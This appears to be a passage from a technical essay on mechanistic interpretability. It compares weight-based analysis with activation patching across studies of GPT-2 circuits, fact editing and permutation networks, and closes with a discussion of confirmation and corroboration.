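Suppose a head in GPT-2 small has 64 equally strong components, one with a score of 0.5 and the rest at the chance level of 0.036. The head's overall score is only 0.072, which nobody would notice because most pairs of heads in a trained model are well away from chance. Scoring each component separately makes the one at 0.5 obvious.

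Merullo and colleagues label components by layer, head and rank, counting from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third component of head 8.6. Its score with the QK matrix of name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. Some of that gap comes from picking the highest of 64 scores, but if the scores were normally distributed, the highest would on average be only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Duplicate token head 3.0 had two components that stood out in its connection to the S-inhibition heads. No component stood out in the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, so the method worked for two of the three types of composition.

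Merullo and colleagues knew which heads to compare because Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit. Their prediction from the weights was only about which of a head's 64 components carries the signal.

### Interventions on the channel

To test this, they set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Removing the dominant component of a single S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, but removing it from head 7.3 had little effect.

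A stronger test kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. The difference in attention fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the component with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when it was the one with the largest singular value. The strongest direction a head writes is therefore not the one that matters here, and only the comparison with the later head's weights identified the one that does.

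Merullo and colleagues next replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that component 8.10.1 writes. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 attended less to the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was correct. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues had inferred from patching that heads such as 8.10 pass on a position, and Merullo and colleagues found the same signal in a direction computed from the weights alone.

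Makelov and colleagues objected that an intervention on a few directions may work through a normally dormant pathway. In response, Merullo and colleagues patched only the dominant directions between pairs of similar IOI sentences, which removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the model's answer in 35% of pairs. Makelov and colleagues had reported 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for this effect, and −8% and 0% for a baseline. The weight-based directions came close to the optimised one although nobody had fitted them to the output. They probably do not account for the heads' whole effect, because Wang and colleagues removed 128% of the logit difference when they patched the four whole heads between sentences with the first two names swapped.

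The channel also matters in a task that was not used to discover the circuit. In the laundry list task, a prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied three of the dominant components together and found that different regions of the resulting space made head 9.9 attend to different items on the list. With around ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. When they set the components to the region for the correct item, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The intervention isn't a practical fix, because they had to know the answer to choose the region, but it shows that the channel can select among more than two items.

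### New connections to head 9.9

In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues tried to recover the IOI circuit from weights alone. They took component 7.9.6, which belongs to an S-inhibition head, and scored its connections to all earlier and later heads. They circled the IOI circuit's heads in plots of these scores and judged by eye that these heads stood out more clearly than without the decomposition. They set no cut-off and did not count right and wrong connections, so their claim to have found almost the full circuit has no error rate. They also used the known circuit to choose 7.9.6 as the starting point.

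Their search for other connections to 9.9 found four heads, besides the S-inhibition heads, with a component that scored highly with 9.9's QK matrix (6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3). None of these four belongs to the IOI circuit, though 8.3 had the highest score of all. Roughly, then, only half of the eight connections are part of the circuit, even if all four S-inhibition heads are counted as hits.

The other four are not necessarily mistakes, because the model may use them elsewhere. Merullo and colleagues investigated head 8.3 further. It scored 0% on a test of name copying, compared with 100% for 9.9, and removing 8.3's dominant component lowered 9.9's preference for the indirect object by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, 8.3 seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next. They tested this with 84 verb-noun pairs. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", the head put about 35% of its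 attention on the noun, compared with about 5% when the verb did not suit the noun.

Merullo and colleagues also predicted from the weights that head 8.3 influences where head 9.9 attends. Adding a large multiple of 8.3's dominant direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the relevant word from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied across examples. They consider an interaction likely and leave a rigorous test to others. This was their only intervention on a previously unknown connection, and its results were much weaker than those of their interventions on the IOI channel.

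### Overlap between subspaces

The composition score gives most weight to the directions a head uses most strongly. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira tried the opposite and treated all directions alike. They took the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to and the one that a later head's queries, keys or values read from. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

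$$PK = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, found by pairing the closest directions in the two subspaces, then the next closest, and so on. The value is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream average $64^2/768$, or about 5.3. Two heads that share all 64 directions always get the highest possible value, whereas their composition score is only 0.125 if both use every direction equally strongly.

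Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by the projection kernel and by the composition score, then checked how well each ranking picked out heads with a known role in the IOI task. They counted 36 such heads, including previous-token and induction heads with high attention scores that they added to those from the IOI study. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is roughly the share of selected heads that are correct, averaged as one moves down the list. The projection kernel scored 0.395 on average over queries, keys and values, and the composition score 0.265.

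A quarter of GPT-2 small's heads are on the list, so a random ranking should score about 0.25. The composition score did barely better than chance at finding IOI heads, and the projection kernel did moderately better. For connections to values, it scored only 0.289, while two general measures of similarity between matrices scored above 0.4. The projection kernel also had the best average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with 0.268 and 0.251.

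The 20 strongest connections to queries included those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers, as Wang and colleagues had described. But the connections from the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads were missing even when Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the top 30 of each type. The weight analysis thus recovered part of the last step of the IOI algorithm but not the step before it.

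This comparison is not a blind test, because Yamagiwa and colleagues judged their measures by how well those measures reproduced the IOI labels. They acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships that IOI does not label. They also did not ablate any of the predicted connections.

They made one prediction without a label to guide them. Head 4.7 had strong connections from many earlier heads and to many later ones, so they reasoned that it might simply pass on the information at its own position. When they ran the model, the head did attend mostly to its own position. Its purpose is still unclear, because the residual stream already carries the same information forward.

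### A map of every connection

Wang, who is not the Wang of the IOI study, mapped connections between heads in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families without choosing a behaviour first. Many pairs of heads in a trained model score well above chance, so he compared each pair with others of the same type and the same number of layers apart. He kept the pairs that stood out, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. In GPT-2 small this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities.

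One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. It also contained name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but not the third name mover, 10.0. If the 133 clustered heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, five given heads would end up together about once in 440 attempts. The real chance is higher because induction heads resemble one another and may share connections for that reason alone. However, the algorithm put these seven heads together in all ten runs.

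Head 4.11, the previous-token head, also had the highest composition score for the keys of every induction head. Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant component in its connection to 5.5, but the two results are compatible. To let an induction head match any token, a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of thousands of tokens, which probably takes many directions. The undivided score adds these up, while the decomposition spreads them over many components, so none dominates. However, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that 4.11 overlaps strongly with the keys of many heads, so it might also rank high for heads that have nothing to do with induction.

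To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. He measured in-context copying as the drop in loss from the first block to the second. He then fixed the output of each head in the community at its average. As controls, he did the same to random sets of the same size, some with the same number of heads in each layer as the community and others drawn entirely from outside it. The table shows how much of the copying each ablation removed, with medians over five sets for the controls.

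| Model | Heads in community | Community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community | Top five induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60.0% |
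| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% | 41.3% |

A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the copied block worse than the first one. Wang says the result replicates across six models, but the controls support this unevenly. The result is clear in GPT-2 small and medium and fairly clear in Pythia-160m. In GPT-Neo, random heads did almost as much damage as the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 43% of all heads, so the result is weak evidence of where copying happens. The figure for random heads in the same layers of that model is high because those layers had too few heads outside the community, so half of each control set came from the community.

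Removing the community without its five induction heads is more informative, because the other 25 heads had not already been identified from their behaviour. In GPT-2 small, these 25 heads accounted for 72.9% of copying, compared with 2.8% for matched random heads. In GPT-2 medium, the figure was 75.4%, although removing the top five induction heads had reduced copying by only 4.7%. Wang had therefore used the weights to find important heads outside his top five. But the cutoff of five is arbitrary, and some of the other 25 may be induction heads with slightly lower attention scores. A better test would compare the community of 30 with the 30 heads that have the highest attention scores, but Wang compared it only with the top five.

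The heads also depend on one another in ways that ablating one head at a time doesn't reveal. In GPT-2 small, removing head 4.11 alone reduced copying by 1.9%. Removing the other 24 heads reduced it by 13.5%, though one of the five random control sets for that test reduced it by 36.1%. When Wang removed all 25 heads, copying fell by 72.9%. He attributes this to redundancy, as with the backup name movers.

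Wang drew the communities from weights alone, but he used knowledge of the heads' behaviour to choose which community to test. He ablated this one because he already knew it contained the induction heads. Each of the other four is a prediction that its heads work together, and the functions of those four communities remain unknown.

Wang also used the map to rank neurons by how strongly they write to the five induction heads. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 100 had almost no effect, but removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced copying by 19.5%. Removing random neurons from the same layers reduced it by 0.1%. In Pythia-160m, the corresponding reductions were 37.1% and 5.1%. The ranking is informative, even though no small group of neurons is essential.

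### Two directions for in-context copying

Wang then asked which directions of the residual stream the heads as a whole use most. Let $X$ stand for each head's query, key, value and output matrices in turn, and for the embedding and unembedding matrices, all written with columns in the residual stream. He added up

$$S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\mathrm{tr}(X X^\top)}$$

The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that these matrices together read and write most strongly, with each matrix counting equally. From the top ten, he selected the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. He removed both from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

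This destroyed 82–96% of in-context copying in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%. Wang left out GPT-Neo, the seventh model he had mapped, because removing even random directions destroyed 60–98% of its copying.

Loss on ordinary text also rose, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the three Pythia models. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict any text, and their failure to copy is unsurprising. The damage to the GPT-2 models was more specific to copying. In GPT-2 small, the two leading principal components of the activations destroyed almost as much copying as Wang's directions (87.4% compared with 92.3%), but raised the loss on ordinary text by 7.0 nats, compared with 1.6 for Wang's directions.

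The weights supplied ten candidate directions, and Wang also used what researchers know about induction to choose two of them. He looked for positional directions because induction heads find their target by its position after an earlier token. In Pythia-160m, the positional pair destroyed 95.8% of copying, while the two directions with the largest eigenvalues destroyed only 46%. The Pythia models have no table of position embeddings, so he had to estimate their positional information from activations to make the selection.

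### Induction and IOI as test cases

Elhage and colleagues originally used composition scores to explain induction heads, so a map built from these scores is most likely to succeed on induction. The IOI circuit contains induction heads and previous-token heads, so IOI is not a fully separate test. Most of the work on connections has also used GPT-2 small, which Merullo and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

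The results for connections are strongest where researchers knew the answer beforehand. The direction between the S-inhibition heads and head 9.9 controls which name the model avoids, and the community containing the induction heads accounts for nearly all copying in GPT-2 small. For head 8.3, whose function nobody knew, the predicted influence on 9.9 was small and inconsistent. This may be partly because a good experiment is easier to design for a familiar behaviour. IOI comes with matched sentences and an agreed score, while Merullo and colleagues had to guess what 8.3 does before they could test it. Elhelo and Geva avoided this difficulty because they scored heads for a specified function and so knew what prompt to write, but a list of heads with the same function is not yet a circuit.

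Many newer models, including Llama, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so a head no longer has one fixed QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to compute query and key composition scores cleanly in such models. Many newer models also have several heads share the same key and value weights, which led to tied scores when Yamagiwa and colleagues analyzed Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. OV matrices remain readable under both designs, though Elhelo and Geva found that heads with shared weights in the Llama-3.1 models often implement the same relation.

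## Cases where the two kinds of evidence conflict or mislead together

Patching a whole head or MLP replaces its entire output on a text. To find out which part of that output matters, researchers can replace only the part along one direction, as Merullo and colleagues did with the signal to head 9.9. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's answer through a direction that the model does not normally use. Researchers can find signs of this in the weights, but not in the model's output alone.

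### A patch in two dimensions

Let $a$ and $b$ be a component's activations on two texts, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching from $a$ into $b$ along $v$ gives

$$b' = b + (v^\top a - v^\top b)\,v$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. The patch can only change the output if the two texts differ along $v$ and if later components respond to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues point out that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

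Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The horizontal coordinate varies with the text, but later components ignore it. Later components do respond to the vertical coordinate, but it is 0 on every text. Take $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$. Patching the horizontal coordinate alone gives $(1, 0)$, which has no effect on the output. Patching the vertical coordinate alone replaces 0 with 0. But if $v$ points diagonally, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$ and the result is

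$$b' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The vertical coordinate now has a value that no text produces, and the output changes. Makelov and colleagues call the horizontal direction causally disconnected and the vertical one dormant. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the model stores the relevant information along the diagonal.

Researchers would rarely find such a diagonal by chance, but they often search for directions with an optimiser. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, changes the output in the desired way. Its objective rewards this change regardless of how the patch produces it.

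### Testing the direction against the MLP's weights

MLPs have plenty of room for disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and maps them back to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream with a matrix $W_{out}$. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations must therefore map to zero. Any direction in this space splits into a part that $W_{out}$ ignores and a part that it reads, $v = v_{null} + v_{row}$, and the patch changes the MLP's output by

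$$W_{out}(b' - b) = \left(v^\top a - v^\top b\right) W_{out}\, v_{row}$$

The ignored part, $v_{null}$, affects the size of the change, although it cannot reach the output by itself. Removing $v_{null}$ and patching again shows how much the patch depends on it.

Makelov and colleagues did this for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task, but DAS found a direction in it that seemed to carry the order of the two names. The table compares this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream after the same layer. Values above 100% mean that the model, on average, scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

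| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part $W_{out}$ ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the correct name, while patching one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. The weights explain this conflict. Part of the direction has no effect on the output of $W_{out}$, and removing that part eliminates most of the patching effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same kind of test.

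That second test depends on patching as well as weights. Every direction of the residual stream after layer 8 can be read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the query matrices of the three name movers to define what later components read. Wang and colleagues had identified those heads by path patching. If patching had picked out the wrong heads, the test would have used the wrong matrices.

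The most persuasive evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues scaled its output to match the real MLP's, used DAS to find a direction in its hidden activations, and patched along that direction. They then added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch of this kind does not show that the real MLP has learned anything about them. Success requires only that the incoming residual stream contains the order of the names and that $W_{out}$ can write in the direction that the name movers read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

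### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

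Wu and colleagues object that the patch to the MLP switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They add that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference but barely changes the model's output. But GPT-2 small is rarely so undecided on this task. At the average logit difference of 3.3, a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds on the right name from about 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues also note that circuits usually spread a signal over several components, so one component can matter without being able to switch the answer alone.

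The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching from a sentence about the Colosseum. The patches often worked, and the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W_{out}$ maps to zero. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained and tested on the same pair of facts is only fitted to return one answer, and that nobody should expect it to explain how the model recalls facts. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting doesn't account for the IOI result, because the test sentences in that experiment used names, objects, places and a template that had not appeared in training.

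Wu and colleagues also argue that the weight test rejects directions it should accept. In their example, a small network from the original paper turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output always equals $x$, and the third value seems to carry it. Patching the third value from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives 5, as it should. The output weights read only the part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ of this direction, and when Wu and colleagues patch with that part alone, they get 1.8. By this measure, the direction is an illusion, even though it obviously carries the signal.

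The output is 1.8 only if the shortened vector is used without rescaling. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the vectors, but they say this would make the discrepancy larger, which is wrong for this example. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though, because the supposedly illusory direction in this network also passes it. The network outputs a single number, so its output weights respond to only one direction. The components of both candidates along that direction point the same way, so the example is too small to settle anything about the test.

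Their more general point is right. Activations vary in many directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that the model really uses can have an ignored part. Finding one is therefore not evidence against the direction. The important measure is how much of the direction's effect depends on the ignored part, which was a great deal for the MLP direction and very little for the residual stream direction.

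A harder problem is that the MLP can be described in two ways. In the two-dimensional example, both diagonals vary with the text and reach the output, but their effects cancel in normal operation. So one could say that the MLP contains two active signals that always cancel, or one ignored direction and one dormant direction. The activations and weights are the same under both descriptions, so neither patching nor weight analysis can distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation. They prefer the dormant description because the alternative would require such cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, including a random one.

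The two sides agree about where the order of the names can be found. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of answers, while patching one in the MLP switched only 4%. The dispute, however, is over what to call a direction that affects the output only when someone patches it. A circuit is a claim about what the model does without intervention, so I would not count such a direction as a component.

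### Locating a fact and editing it

The factual-recall experiments also bear on an older puzzle about editing. Causal tracing is a form of denoising that researchers use to locate facts. They add random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restore the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Meng and colleagues used the results to decide which layer to change with ROME, a method that replaces one fact with another by editing an MLP's weights:

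$$W_{out}' = W_{out} + p\,q^\top$$

The vector $q$ responds to the MLP's activation for the subject, and $p$ supplies the output that leads to the new answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing indicates a fact is stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, predicts correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

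These percentages overstate how clear the result is. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task closely resembled tracing itself, with noise on the subject and the original fact as the target.

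Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism. They found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL were very similar to an intervention along a single direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that the original $W_{out}$ maps to zero, the success score fell below 0.001. The MLP's activations vary between subjects along many directions that $W_{out}$ maps to zero, and an edit can attach a new output to any of them. For the edit to work, the layer must receive information about which subject the text mentions, but it need not have stored anything about that subject.

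The conflict between tracing and editing largely disappears because tracing measures which activations restore the original answer, while editing measures which weights someone can change to produce a new one. Both results can be correct for the same fact at different layers. Editing also isn't weight analysis, because it changes the weights without first working out what they do. Many studies support a claim about location by editing the model there, but Hase and colleagues conclude that if an edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success at the predicted layer is no evidence for the prediction. A useful test would have to show that similar edits fail elsewhere.

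Later studies complicate the evidence from both causal tracing and weight edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds that many causal traces do not show the pattern Meng and colleagues described, in which MLPs recall facts and attention copies them to the output. It also finds that ROME edits often fail to carry over to synonyms or to the same fact stated in reverse, so a successful edit may have changed an association between particular words rather than a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which tracing results depend on the wording. For the Eiffel Tower's location, the peak moved between layers 12, 16 and 20 as the sentence changed. These are only a few examples, but they make it harder to say what a single layer's tracing effect measures.

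*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified. Tracing, a gradient method and MLP ablation agreed closely in both models, so their agreement did not show whether edits would follow the same pattern. The 0.98 correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts within a layer. A model can have a range of layers that is generally good for both tracing and editing even if tracing doesn't show which layer is best for a particular fact.

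Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, as in *Moir* (2026) and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this practice, since layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures. However, three of the four gains were below half a percentage point, and the last layers are a weak baseline, since ROME did worst at the last layer of GPT-J.

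### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

In these disputes, a second kind of evidence at least exposed a problem with the first. But weights and ablations can also both support an explanation that other researchers then reject, as happened with small networks trained to multiply permutations.

A permutation rearranges a list, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five items. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and output their product $ab$. They explained the result with representation theory, which assigns each permutation $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ such that multiplying matrices matches multiplying permutations. According to their account, the embeddings convert the inputs to $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the hidden layer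 multiplies these to get $\rho(ab)$, and the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the logit

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(ab\,c^{-1})$$

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here it is largest when $ab\,c^{-1}$ is the permutation that changes nothing, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

The evidence for Chughtai and colleagues' account looked strong. The main network used only two of the possible representations, "sign" and "standard", and their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with an approximation built from these traces, the test loss fell by 70%. The embedding and unembedding matrices had a rank of 17 out of a possible 120, exactly what the two representations require. The researchers could also extract $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden activations. Ablating the parts that were important in their account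 destroyed performance, and ablating the rest did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setting in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached what they describe as completely different conclusions. They found that the input to almost every hidden neuron took only a few distinct values. These values corresponded to cosets, which are equal-sized sets of permutations that share a property, such as putting item 5 first.

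One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the product puts item 5 in first place. The permutation on the right acts first and puts item 5 in some place, and the one on the left then moves the contents of some place to the front. The product puts item 5 first exactly when these are the same place. The neuron adds one number for each permutation:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
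| Added if the left permutation moves this place to the front | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Added if the right permutation puts item 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 0 if the places match and nonzero otherwise. The neuron's activation function sets negative sums to 0, so the network needs further neurons with other values to cover those cases. With 25 such tests, one for each item and place, the network can identify any permutation of five items. Stander and colleagues then tested their account with causal experiments.

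Much of the earlier evidence fits this algorithm equally well. Suppose a network gives each candidate $c$ one point for every place in which it agrees with $ab$. The total is the number of items that $ab\,c^{-1}$ leaves in place, and by a standard result this is

$$1 + \mathrm{tr}\,\rho_{standard}(ab\,c^{-1})$$

Adding 1 to every logit changes no prediction, so the network's answers would match the "standard" part of Chughtai and colleagues' formula exactly. The rank of the embeddings also fits. Apart from a constant, functions that depend on where a permutation puts a single item span the same 16 dimensions as the standard representation, and the sign of the permutation adds one more. The results of the 25 tests are the entries of a matrix that represents $ab$, so one would expect to find such a matrix in the activations.

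The ablations were no better at distinguishing the two accounts, because Chughtai and colleagues chose what to remove by dividing the network according to its representations, and both algorithms need only the sign and standard parts. The weights and the ablations therefore supported the same answer partly because they relied on the same division. If Stander and colleagues are right, both kinds of evidence correctly showed which information the network uses but misled the researchers about how the hidden layer combines it.

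The calculation also suggests the two accounts are closer than "completely different" implies. For this type of coset, they agree about the embeddings and logits but differ about the hidden layer. The networks also used other kinds of cosets, to which the calculation doesn't directly apply.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

An ablation shows how well an explanation does on the inputs that someone tried. A proof can cover all inputs, and it can show how much of the network's success an explanation accounts for. Split each logit into the part that the explanation predicts, $e_c$, and a remainder, $r_c$. If the right answer leads every other answer by at least $m$ in the predicted part, and no remainder is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the network must answer correctly whenever

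$$m > 2\varepsilon$$

For the standard representation, the trace is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other, because two different permutations must disagree in at least two places. So $m$ is 2, and remainders smaller than 1 cannot change the answer. Deriving this limit on the remainders from the weights proves that the network is always right. If the limit holds for only some inputs, the fraction of inputs it covers is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

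Testing all 14,400 pairs of permutations would also establish the accuracy, but would require no understanding of the network. A compact proof aims to establish a bound on the accuracy with less computation, by using the structure that the explanation describes. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so an incomplete explanation gives a weaker bound or needs more computation. Researchers can therefore compare rival explanations by how strong a bound they give and how much computation they need.

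In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs on networks of this kind and proposed another account, the ρ-set circuit. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) A ρ-set is a set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. ρ-sets connect the two earlier accounts, because the permutations whose matrices send one vector in the set to another form a coset.

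A proof of this kind needs no replacement activations or sample of test inputs, but it guarantees the model's accuracy, not which algorithm it uses. Two explanations that predict the same logits, as the coset and representation accounts nearly do here, could lead to equally good bounds unless the proof also uses what they claim about the hidden layer. Such a proof also requires every input to have a definite right answer, which is true of multiplying permutations but not of most language tasks.

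## When agreement counts as corroboration

Ablations and weight analysis both supported Chughtai and colleagues' account of how small networks multiply permutations, but Stander and colleagues rejected it. Two methods that agree provide better evidence than one only if they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how to state this condition and have used "confirmation" and "corroboration" in conflicting ways.

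### Confirmation, corroboration and severe tests

In the probabilistic tradition, evidence $E$ confirms a claim $H$ whenever it makes the claim more probable:

$$P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

In the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Rudolf Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirmation", a rise in a claim's probability and a high probability. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) calls evidence that makes a claim probable "absolute confirmation", and points out that a single instance cannot in general provide this for a generalisation. Finding that a head copies "Mary" makes it more probable that the head copies every name, but the general claim may still be improbable. If any rise in probability counts as confirmation, repeating a patching experiment confirms a circuit as long as it adds some support.

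Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), used "corroboration" in a different sense, to mean a theory's survival of severe tests, which are tests whose predicted result would be unlikely if the theory were false. He denied that survival makes a theory more probable, because he thought universal laws have a probability of zero on any evidence. A claim about one head in GPT-2 small is not a universal law, so this reason has less force for circuits. Carnap translated Popper's German term *Bewährung* as "confirmation", and Popper accepted this translation for some years before he settled on "corroboration".

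*Case Study* is part of a website called Mechanistic Validity. The site attributes the contrast to Popper but draws it between support from the same family of methods and support from an independent family. It names no author, and its taxonomy page lists 16 May 2026 as the last update. The site is best treated as an anonymous proposal, not an agreed standard.

Popper's severity and the site's independence are different properties. Wang and colleagues ran a severe test when they searched for sets of heads that would make their completeness test fail, but they ran it by patching. Campregher and colleagues used a different method, listing the tokens associated with their heads' singular vectors, but they had no rule for what counted as a mismatch, so the claim could hardly fail.

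Mechanistic Validity is inconsistent about which methods are independent. One page lists causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, among the methods that could corroborate a patching result. Another page, *Evidence Families*, puts causal scrubbing in the same family as patching and warns that the two share failure modes. The second page is right, since both methods swap activations and measure the output. A list of methods therefore can't establish independence without an argument about their errors.

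### Independent errors

Write $A^+$ and $B^+$ for a claim passing test A and test B. The two tests have independent errors if

$$P(B^+ \mid A^+, H) = P(B^+ \mid H) \quad \text{and} \quad P(B^+ \mid A^+, \neg H) = P(B^+ \mid \neg H)$$

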